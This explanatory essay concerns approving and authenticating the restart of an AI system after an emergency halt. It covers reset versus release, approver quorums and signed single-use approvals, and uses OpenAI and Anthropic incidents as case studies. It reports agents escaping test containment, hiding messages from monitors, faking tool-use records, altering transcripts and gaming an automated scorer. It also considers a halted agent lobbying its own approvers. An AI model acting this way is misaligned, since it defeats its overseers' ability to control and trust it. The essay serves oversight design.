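# Restarting an AI System After an Emergency Halt: Approval, Authentication and Audit

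## Halting, isolating and releasing an AI system

An emergency halt stops an AI system immediately because someone judges that letting it continue is unsafe. Someone must later decide whether the system may run again. Factory machinery has long had settled rules for what happens after an emergency stop, but AI systems have no comparable rules. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when operation may resume.

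*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems compliant as they change, points out that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide faults rather than correct them.

### From halt to observation

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can run commands and send network requests) to install software updates on 40 servers, with one copy of the agent running on each. At 02:10 the engineer on duty halts all 40 copies because one has just used a credential (a stored key that opens a system) for the billing database, although its task didn't involve that database. By then 31 servers have their updates, eight are waiting and one is halfway through. The servers carry on with their ordinary work, so customers notice nothing. Under the company's rules, the agent may run again only if three of five named approvers agree.

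Between 02:10 and normal service lie seven states.

| State | What is running | What is not running | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The servers, their ordinary software, the logs | All 40 copies of the agent | Isolation of every copy |
| Isolation | As before | The agent, and also its network access, tools, credentials and contact with users | A release |
| Investigation | The investigators' own tools, working on preserved data | The agent | A finding on the cause and the repair |
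| Reset | Nothing new | The agent, though the block set at 02:10 is gone | The approvers' decision |
| Release | Nothing new | The agent, until someone starts it | A start command |
| Restart | The agent, with whatever access the release allows | Whatever the release withholds | The agent's return to work |
| Observation | The agent, plus extra monitoring | Any access still withheld | Normal service, or another halt |

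The only overlap between the states is isolation, which begins just after the halt and lasts through the investigation and the reset. Isolation is a separate step because a stopped program can still hold live credentials and open network routes, and restarting it, by accident or otherwise, lets it use them again. The billing credential also needs to be cancelled because another program with a copy could keep using it.

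A reset is a technical step that clears the stored setting that makes every start command fail. A release is a decision to end isolation, in whole or in part, made by people with the authority to do so. *ARC-2* begins recovery with a "shadow mode", in which a person confirms each consequential output before it takes effect, then moves to a supervised trial, and lists the formal audit only after both. Shadow mode is already a partial release, because the system is running. This order seems too permissive after an emergency halt, because the cause may still be unknown when the trial begins.

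### Resetting without restarting

The rule that a reset may permit a restart but must never cause one comes from machine safety. The central text is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard numbered ISO 13850. It requires the stop to hold, and start commands to have no effect, until a person resets it by hand. It also requires that a reset not start the machine: "The reset shall not initiate machine start up." IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, requires that the reset "not restart the machinery but only permit restarting" (IEC, 2016). If people have pressed several emergency stops, each must be reset before the machinery can start. The European Union's Machinery Regulation uses almost the same words. ISO (1996) had already drawn the idea as a timeline running from stop to reset to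 the point where machinery "can be restarted".

If freeing the stop button also started the motor, a careless twist could injure a colleague who still had an arm in the machine. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, guidance from a maker of safety equipment, adds that the reset should wait until the hazard is safely gone and should be done at the device that triggered the stop. Where a person standing there cannot see the whole danger area, the plant may need additional reset devices. With 40 servers, nobody can see the whole danger area from any one spot, which is a large part of why an AI system needs a formal release as well as a reset.

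Ordinary server software often breaks the rule by default. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any stopped program within seconds, which is helpful after a crash but wrong after an emergency halt. The Machinery Regulation covers a similar fault by requiring that machinery not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection comes back.

Recent designs for AI agents differ on this point. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) treats a halt as a "controlled suspension". The system computes its authority to act from what it can currently observe, and halts when the computation gives no answer. It then gathers the missing observations or narrows what it is trying to do, and computes again. If this gives an answer, execution resumes without further human action. That seems reasonable when the halt was caused by a missing observation, but it's a poor fit for the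 02:10 halt, where the agent had everything it needed and did the wrong thing.

*Faramesh* (2026) comes closer to the machine rule. When its control layer defers an action to a person, the person's approval changes the recorded state, and the layer then evaluates the action again before anything is executed. But if the new evaluation permits the action, the layer forwards it at once, without a separate start command. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) sorts responses to failure into those that continue the task (retry, rollback, resume, replan) and those that withhold it (halt, escalate). For mixed responses such as "freeze and verify", it requires the rules to state beforehand whether passing the verification lets the task continue or only supplies evidence for a later decision. After an emergency halt, passing the verification should only supply evidence.

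### Why stopping and releasing need different rules

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to stop a machine, and the design should spare that person from having to weigh the effects first. Starting is subject to stricter conditions, and IEC 60204-1 allows it only when all the relevant safety functions are in place and working. If a machine needs several control stations to start it, the operators must press all the start controls together, but a stop command from any one station must work wherever the risk assessment calls for it. The rule that three of five approvers must agree to restart an AI system similarly requires more people for starting than for stopping.

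Halting an agent takes less evidence than releasing it. Suppose that running the agent while it is dangerous would do 100 times as much harm as going without it for the same period. Halting is then the better choice unless the chance of danger is below 1 in 100. One unexplained use of a billing credential is enough to justify the halt, but getting the chance back below 1 in 100 takes an investigation. If the 02:10 halt was a mistake, the company has lost some hours of updates on nine servers, while a mistaken release would put an agent with unexplained behavior back on all 40.

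People may fail to use a stop even when they need no permission. Perez describes how a man died after his clothing caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. Any extra condition on halting, such as a second signature or a call to a manager, can only add to that hesitation.

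### When the halt is itself a danger

By the arithmetic above, the rule no longer holds when an outage would also do serious harm. If an outage would do half as much harm as the hazard, a halt is right only when danger is more likely than not. An agent that assigns ambulances to calls or balances an electricity grid might be in that position.

Machine standards have long addressed the hazards that an emergency stop can create. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it forbids a stop that creates additional hazards. A magnetic chuck, which grips a spinning workpiece, may have to stay on after everything else stops. An emergency stop should normally cover the whole machine, but ISO allows it to cover less where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards. IEC lets designers keep the motors powered after a stop if cutting power would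 add risk, provided that something monitors the stopped condition and safely removes the power if that condition fails. Perez notes that an unwarranted escalator stop can injure the riders.

Designers handle these exceptions in advance, so the person at the button has no extra decision to make. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop followed by a cut, and designers use the risk assessment to choose which one the emergency button triggers. For the ambulance agent, a controlled stop might mean passing open calls to human dispatchers and then cutting the agent off.

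Pressure for an early release will also be strongest in these cases. But the people who depend on a service can sometimes get it without the halted system. Dispatchers working by telephone, or last year's software, may restore enough of the service to let the investigation finish.

### What an AI system adds to ordinary machinery

Unlike a factory press, the agent exists in 40 places, and perhaps also on a forgotten test server or in a saved image that some recovery script will load. The engineer halts all the copies because they share a model and instructions, so a fault in one is probably a fault in the rest. Control may also be divided, and Perez warns that a stop at one point can leave the activity running elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped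 the intrusion without knowing its source, but had no means of halting the agents themselves. By Perez's account, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

The half-updated server may also have sent requests that can still take effect after 02:10. *Permission to Retry* (2026) lists three questions to answer before an agent resumes: whether a new request has current authorisation, whether an earlier one can still complete, and whether lasting evidence is enough to settle the matter.

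Unlike an industrial press, an agent produces a running account of what it did and why. If the agent writes that it opened the billing database to check a version, that explanation is output from the system under investigation and may be wrong or made up. The database's own access record is better evidence, provided the agent could not have edited it.

Lastly, the system might act to influence its own release. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable system can strategically evade or resist interruption. He is writing about the halt, but the same concern applies to release, which may be easier to manipulate because it depends on what people believe. An agent with access to email could write to an approver, and one with access to the incident file could draft the summary that all five approvers read. Perez also reports interference with an evaluation, in which the July agents set about evading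 the automated scorer that graded them. EU law addresses a related risk in machinery, which must not generate changes to its own settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations. For the 40 servers, isolation therefore has to cut the agent off from the approvers and the evidence as well as from the billing database.

### Hashes, digital signatures and nonces

The servers receive the approvers' decision as data, and a program there must verify that the decision is genuine, unaltered and new. Most of this verification uses three standard tools.

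A hash is a short string calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Investigators can therefore hash the agent's files during the night and confirm days later that the files have not changed, though a matching hash does not show that the files are safe.

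A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33 and the private key is 7. Suppose an approver wants to sign a statement whose hash is 4. She raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is her signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the statement so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match the new hash. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

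A valid signature proves that someone used the private key, but not that the approver read the evidence or still controlled the key.

A valid signature does not prove that an approval is new. Suppose the approvers sign a release on Tuesday, the agent misbehaves again, and the engineer halts it on Friday. Somebody could resend Tuesday's approvals, and the signatures would still be valid. A nonce, a value that the checking program accepts only once, prevents this. If Tuesday's release carries the number 7731, the program records that number as used and rejects the copy on Friday. *HALO* (2026) applies the same idea to single actions by an agent. A blocked action cannot proceed on its old authority; a new attempt needs current evidence, a new single-use token and a sequence number that no earlier attempt has used. These protections depend on keeping the list of used numbers, because a server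 that loses its list in a crash would accept 7731 again.

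## Choosing who may approve a release

The company with the 40 halted servers has to name five people whose signatures will count toward approving a release. Some staff are poor candidates because they would be judging their own work. Others would be suitable individually but share a manager or an office with someone else on the list.

### Separating the roles

The incident involves four jobs besides approving the release. The duty engineer halts the agent, an investigator finds out why it used the billing credential, another engineer repairs the fault, and an operator gives the start command after the release.

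| Role | Task | May the same person also approve the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Person who halts | Stops the agent on suspicion | Yes, as one of several |
| Investigator | Establishes the cause | No |
| Repair engineer | Removes the cause | No |
| Operator | Starts the agent after release | Yes, if software checks the other approvals first |

The investigator and the repair engineer can't approve the release because the approvers are judging their work. An engineer who has spent two days on a repair wants it to be good enough, and if she overlooked something while making it, she will probably overlook it again while reviewing it. A small company may have to let one person investigate and repair. She might then settle on the fault she knows how to fix, so somebody else should confirm the cause before she starts the repair.

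The duty engineer who halted the system can be an approver. She acted on suspicion, so a later release doesn't mean she was wrong to halt it. But the company shouldn't require her approval, because the release would then depend on one person who has been up all night.

Perez separates the authority to stop a system from what he calls epistemic standing, meaning whose knowledge counts in the decision. The same distinction is also useful when deciding on release. The approvers must hear from the investigator and the repair engineer, who know the most about the fault, but that knowledge does not give either of them the authority to approve the release.

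Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had trouble getting information from its responders to the people in charge. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and later that day they were exchanging messages through folder names.

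OpenAI says the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response when they were dealing with the takeover, although responders had found it eight days earlier. An approver who knew about the messages would have had an obvious question about the rebuilt server. For the 40 servers, the investigator should therefore write to every approver directly, not through the manager whose team wants the agent back.

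### OpenAI's answer to Congress

After the July attack, US House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI about its safeguards. OpenAI replied in a letter, which Casar (2026) dates to 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it to 2 September. *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, adds that the company promised closer monitoring and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during tests. OpenAI did not supply the logs that the lawmakers had requested.

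The letter referred the lawmakers to OpenAI's published reports, and the August technical report sets out who verifies alerts and who halts the activity. Automated monitors notify security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes of detection. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

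Neither news account of the letter mentions anyone with the authority to approve a restart. The technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decision rights that a new protocol will clarify, but it doesn't say who holds that right in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August, two days after the technical report came out. It says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but not who agreed that they were sufficient.

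Outsiders don't know who approved the restart of 7 July, so they can't tell whether the approvers also needed the training run to finish. Casar's reply to OpenAI lists nine unanswered questions, but none is about who approved the restart. OpenAI may well have made the decision carefully. In an August post, it says that it reviewed its paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and that its Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of safety leaders) and a safety committee of its foundation's board had a role in reviewing the repairs.

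Under OpenAI's rule for halting, the activity stops when the staff are unsure. That default is worth copying for releases, so that an approver who is unsure or hasn't answered counts as not having approved.

### What the lockout rule offers

American workplace law already limits who may turn a machine back on after servicing. Before servicing a machine, a worker puts a lock on the device that cuts off its energy. Under federal rule 29 CFR 1910.147(e)(3), the worker who applied the lock must be the one to remove it.

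The rule has an exception for absent workers. According to *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the employer may then direct somebody else to remove the lock if it has already developed and documented a specific procedure and training for doing so. The minimum steps, according to correspondence about the rule reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, are to verify that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to tell the worker that the lock is gone, and make sure the worker knows this on returning to work.

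The duty engineer should not have sole power to release the agent after the halt at 02:10, although the rule would give it to her if applied directly. The rule depends on facts about factory work that don't hold here. OSHA's standard covers servicing and maintenance, and extends to normal production only where workers must bypass a guard or put part of their body into a danger zone. The worker with the lock is therefore usually the person a restart would injure, and she knows best whether her hands are clear. If the agent misbehaves again, however, the harm falls on the company and its customers rather than on the duty engineer, and she can't learn much about whether the agent is now safe from having stopped it.

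The investigator's position is more like the maintenance worker's. A restart while she is copying files from a halted server could overwrite the evidence she needs. The company could let her place her own hold on that server, which nobody else may lift without following a written procedure. The repair engineer could place one too. Lifting the last hold would only mean that nobody is still working on the system, so the approvers would still have to decide whether to restart it.

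The procedure for an absent worker applies here almost unchanged. If the duty engineer has gone home when the approvers meet, the company should confirm that she's away, try to reach her, and make sure she knows about the release before her next shift. She may have seen something that isn't in the file. She might also come back assuming the agent is still off and start work on a server where it's running.

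In the correspondence reprinted by J. J. Keller, the writer found nothing in the rule that forbids using a master key or approves bolt cutters. The rule controls who may remove the lock and under what procedure, but not which tool they use. Software holds nearly always have the equivalent of a master key, an administrator account that can delete them all, so whoever controls that account needs to be subject to the same procedure.

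The lockout exception shouldn't be applied to absent approvers. It lets an employer remove the lock of a worker who has gone home, after checking that the worker is out of danger. An absent approver hasn't made a decision, and following the lockout procedure doesn't let anyone else make it for her.

### One officer, a committee, a quorum or an outsider

The simplest arrangement is to have a single accountable officer approve releases. Everyone then knows whom to ask and who is responsible if a release goes wrong. But an attacker can get a release approved by stealing one person's credentials, as can an impatient chief executive by persuading that person.

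A committee brings more knowledge to the decision and lets its members question each other. But a forceful chair can dominate the discussion, and the minutes may then record an agreement that half the members never really gave. A committee may also have limited powers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so leaders could restart a system against its advice.

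With a quorum, each approver signs separately, and software can count the signatures before anything starts. The approvers can still meet first to find out what the others have noticed. Signing alone afterwards lets a doubtful member refuse without an argument in front of colleagues.

An outside approver doesn't depend on the company's managers for a job, but she may depend on them for access. After the July attack, OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved. Casar complained that these investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had been using message boards since May. METR and Redwood had no say over any restart, but an outside approver under the same limits would be approving the restart of a system she had only partly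 examined. She therefore needs the right to refuse approval if the company has not shown her enough.

More outsiders may soon be in a position to approve a restart. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and the leaders of several rival companies endorsed the idea. Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of AI development and does not set conditions for stopping a system already in operation. It also would not give the evaluators authority to approve a restart, though they would be natural candidates. Approval by a public authority raises separate legal questions, especially when a government ordered the halt.

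For the 40 servers, a quorum with one outside member seems best. The five approvers might be the head of operations, the head of security, the manager responsible for the billing database, a senior engineer from an unrelated team and an outside reviewer. The billing manager is included because her data were at risk. The company can still have an accountable officer who assembles the file, calls the vote and answers for how it was run. The officer's signature should count once, like everyone else's.

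### Why three of five

A higher threshold makes it harder for a thief with stolen keys to release the agent, but also makes it harder for the company to assemble enough approvers. If the approvers are independent, the binomial formula quantifies both effects. For example, if each of n approvers has probability p of being reachable, the chance of reaching at least k of them is the sum of C(n,i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i people from n.

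Suppose each of the five is reachable with probability 0.8. There are ten possible groups of three, and the probability that only the members of a given group are reachable is 0.8³ × 0.2², or 0.02048. The probability that exactly three people are reachable is therefore 0.2048. The probability is 0.4096 for exactly four and 0.3277 for all five. Adding these shows that the company can assemble three approvers 94.2% of the time.

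The same formula applies to stolen keys. Suppose each approver's key has a 0.02 chance of having been stolen by the time the company asks for a release.

| Approvals required, out of five | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that enough keys are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.00008% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.0000003% |

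Requiring three approvals instead of two cuts the risk from stolen keys from about 1 in 260 to about 1 in 13,000, but raises the chance that the company can't assemble a quorum from 0.7% to 5.8%. For an agent that installs updates, that is worthwhile, since the company only has to wait if it can't assemble a quorum. Requiring all five approvals would leave the company without a quorum about two times in three.

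Relying on a single officer to approve a release is worse than requiring three of five, in both availability and security. A single officer is reachable 80% of the time, and her key is compromised 2% of the time.

If a system's outages are dangerous, as with the agent that dispatches ambulances, adding approvers works better than accepting two signatures out of five. With three of seven, enough people are reachable 99.5% of the time and the risk from stolen keys is about 0.03%. Both figures are better than those for two of five.

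If the outside reviewer's signature were compulsory, the company would have to reach her and at least two of the other four, which it could do only 77.8% of the time. The risk from stolen keys would fall only slightly, from 0.008% to 0.005%. The case for requiring her signature therefore has to rest on her judgment and her independence from management.

The 0.8 and the 0.02 are assumptions. A company can estimate the first by calling its approvers at random hours for a few months. The second is much harder to measure, and the exact percentages in the last column are unreliable. The pattern is more reliable, at least while the approvers are independent.

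### When the approvers are not independent

Suppose three of the five keep their keys in the same online vault, and the vault has a 2% chance of compromise. A thief who breaks in gets three keys at once, which is enough for a quorum, so the other two keys add no protection. The chance that somebody can forge a quorum rises from 0.008% to 2%, about 260 times as much.

A shared location has a similar effect on reachability. If three approvers work in one building and all depend on its connection, the company can assemble a quorum only when the building is connected. If the connection works with the same probability of 0.8, a quorum is available 80% of the time instead of 94.2%. In both examples, the probabilities for five approvers are the same as for one.

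A shared manager is worse in one way, because the approval process can be undermined without any security failure. If three approvers report to the manager whose updates are late, she might get all three signatures in one conversation. Each approver would still hold their own key, and every signature check would pass. Shared devices need the same attention, since whoever administers the company's laptops may be able to use keys stored on several of them.

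No more than two of the five approvers should share a manager, a building, a key store or a device administrator. A release needs three signatures, so a thief or manager who controls a shared pair is still one short, and the other three approvers can form a quorum without that pair. The company should check this again whenever somebody changes jobs or moves office.

Approvers can also share a source of information. If all five ask the same AI model to summarise the file, they may all repeat its mistake. The problem is greater if the halted agent runs on that model.

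### Making approval a real decision

Five independent people can still sign without thinking. An approver who receives a long file at 17:50 and is asked for an answer by 18:00 will trust whoever wrote the summary. The company could require a minimum interval between delivering the complete file and accepting the first signature, perhaps two hours, with longer for more complicated incidents.

Mistaken approvals can be analyzed much like stolen keys. Suppose each of the five approvers has a 10% chance of approving a release that should be refused. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will make the mistake only 0.9% of the time. But if they all rely on one misleading summary, they will tend to be wrong together, and the extra approvers add very little protection.

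People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Approvers may do this when an AI-written summary opens with "safe to release". It's hard to say how strong the effect would be among them. Knowing that the file concerns a fault in an AI system might make them more suspicious than usual, or they might trust the summary because a different system wrote it.

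Trusting an agent's own account is a more direct risk. Casar, citing the investigators' published reports, says that the July agents faked records of their tool use and tried to alter transcripts to avoid detection. He adds that the investigators used AI to help with their analysis and could not rule out errors in it. Approvers facing a similar file should each check some of the evidence at its source. The head of security could confirm that the cancelled billing credential no longer works. The billing manager could read the database's access record, and the outside reviewer could pick several transcripts at random and compare them with the server records. If their findings conflict with the summary, they have a reason to delay approval.

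OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September 2026. Its evidence before resuming in October came largely from its own tests. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes setting its strongest models to attack the boundaries meant to contain them, and says it repaired the real weaknesses they found. These tests are useful evidence, and much better than an assurance that the new boundaries ought to hold, but the company that wanted to resume also chose the tests and judged the results.

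METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An approver relying on such a fix should know whether anyone other than those who made it has tested it.

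Refusing a restart also has to be as easy for an approver as allowing one. If refusing requires a ten-page justification and approving requires only a click, the company will get more approvals than the evidence justifies. Either decision should require a sentence or two of reasons.

Repeated requests can turn a refusal into an approval. Suppose each approver has a 30% chance of approving a weak case. The chance that at least three of five do so is 16%. If the company submits the same case four times and they consider it afresh each time, the chance that at least one vote succeeds is 51%. A new vote should therefore require new evidence, and the new file should include the reasons for the earlier refusals.

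### Pressure to restart

Keeping a system off can be expensive. OpenAI said in its August post that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its autumn pause was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That may have been enough time for the repairs, but each day of a pause like this gives someone in the company a reason to want it to end.

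Schedules appear to have affected safety decisions at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to the company on 29 October. The letter says that two employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is second-hand, since the lawmakers took it from The New York Times, and it concerns monitoring rather than a restart. Still, an approver who asks for another week of investigation could hear the same argument.

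The letter also objects to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood. OpenAI's explanation is that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denies dismissing them because they had spoken up about safety. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Whichever account is right, an approver at any AI company who knows of such a case might hesitate to ask an outside expert for a second opinion. Each company should therefore put in writing whom its approvers may consult and what information they may share.

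Habit may add to the commercial pressure. In *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, Kim (2026) calls people's ability to keep a system off after stopping it "reactivation resistance". Kim argues that keeping it off is harder for people whose daily work has become bound up with the system. Two studies support this indirectly. A survey of 301 American adults linked practical use of AI with emotional closeness to it, and a study that followed 234 students in Singapore found that habitual use predicted growing attachment. The American survey questioned people only once, so it is weak evidence about whether use or closeness came first. Neither study asked anyone to decide whether to restart a halted system.

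It makes sense to choose approvers who can do their jobs without the agent. The operations team has been installing the remaining updates by hand since 02:10 and wants to stop. Its head should be an approver because she understands the problems caused by waiting, but if three of the five approvers came from her team, it could release the agent by itself. The approvers' pay and promotion shouldn't depend on how quickly the agent returns. A manager also shouldn't be able to replace an approver while a request is open, because the easiest way around a refusal would then be to appoint somebody else.

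People outside a company have much less influence over a restart. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI had resumed training four weeks earlier and had announced the restart six days before the letter.

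## Lifting a halt ordered by a government

If a regulator had ordered the 02:10 halt, releasing the agent would require the regulator to lift its order as well as signatures from three of the company's five approvers. The company would want to know what evidence might persuade the regulator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was in this position in June 2026. Its two halted models were back in service within three weeks, but outsiders still can't tell what satisfied the government.

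### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners doing defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government, which Perez attributes to the Commerce Department. The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company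 withdrew both models from everyone.

The halt was therefore wider than the order. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider whether they need such checks.

Anthropic disputed the government's evidence the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public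 models could find them too. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account. The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, three less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

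If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests while its product was off the market, and the government has published no findings to compare with the results.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspect ones. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could reproduce both the findings and the exploit. Opus 4.8 may have its own safeguards against such requests. If it doesn't, the repair removed a behavior from Fable 5 that the same user could still get from Opus 4.8. That would fit Anthropic's view that the behavior was never dangerous, but it would make it harder to see why the repair should have changed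 the government's mind.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who agreed, by Anthropic's account | Missing from that account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Ban on access by foreign nationals | The US government | The directive's text |
| 12 June | Withdrawal from all users | Anthropic | Who in the company decided |
| 12 to 30 June | New classifier | Anthropic, working with the government | The government's test results |
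| 26 June | Approval for some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again | The US government | Their names and any conditions |
| 30 June | End of the export controls | The US government | The official responsible and the reasons |
| 1 July | Return of Fable 5 worldwide | Anthropic | Who in the company decided |

Perez says the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Anthropic describes the Amazon report but doesn't reproduce it. The company doesn't explain why American organisations needed approval under an order about foreign nationals, though many of them presumably employ some. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced several commitments, including earlier government access to new models, but didn't say whether the government had asked for any of them in return.

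The only independent check in this case came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards already fit that description, it doesn't explain why the models were unsafe to offer on 12 June and safe on 30 June.

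Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of a common scale for jailbreaks, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little skill they take to use and how easily others could find them. This could help a government decide when to step in, but it would help with lifting an order only if the government also announced, preferably in advance, what score a repaired model must meet.

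### What the AI Kill Switch Act would settle

A bill now in Congress would replace this kind of improvisation with a defined procedure, at least for stopping. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. The text on its sponsor's website is a draft dated 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

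- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown tools;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the system's model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation). It must notify users as far as it can and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

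Preserving the weights would help later approvers, because investigators could study the same model that misbehaved. The weights alone would not be enough for an agent like the one on the 40 servers, because the fault might lie in its instructions, its tools or the permissions on the billing credential. The draft does not define telemetry clearly enough to show whether the company must keep any of those.

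A company that disagrees with an order has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and failing to decide in that time counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days to review the order.

These deadlines suit a company that thinks the order was a mistake, but not one that accepts the order and repairs the fault. If the June directive had been an order under this bill, Anthropic would have had to petition by the afternoon of 14 June, and the Secretary would have had to answer by 19 June at the latest. Hardly anyone could find a cause, train a new classifier and test it within 48 hours. A company that finished its repair in the third week could still write to the Secretary, who could presumably withdraw the order, but the bill does not require a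 reply. Perez, citing the bill as introduced, also finds no time limit and no conditions for resumption.

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would require government review before a powerful model's first release or after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. That is a reasonable way to make a slow agency act when nothing has gone wrong. After an emergency halt, a request to restart should count as refused if the government doesn't respond, as it does in H.R. 9917, but the company should be able to apply again when it has new evidence, and to receive reasons if it is refused again.

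### Objections to the bill

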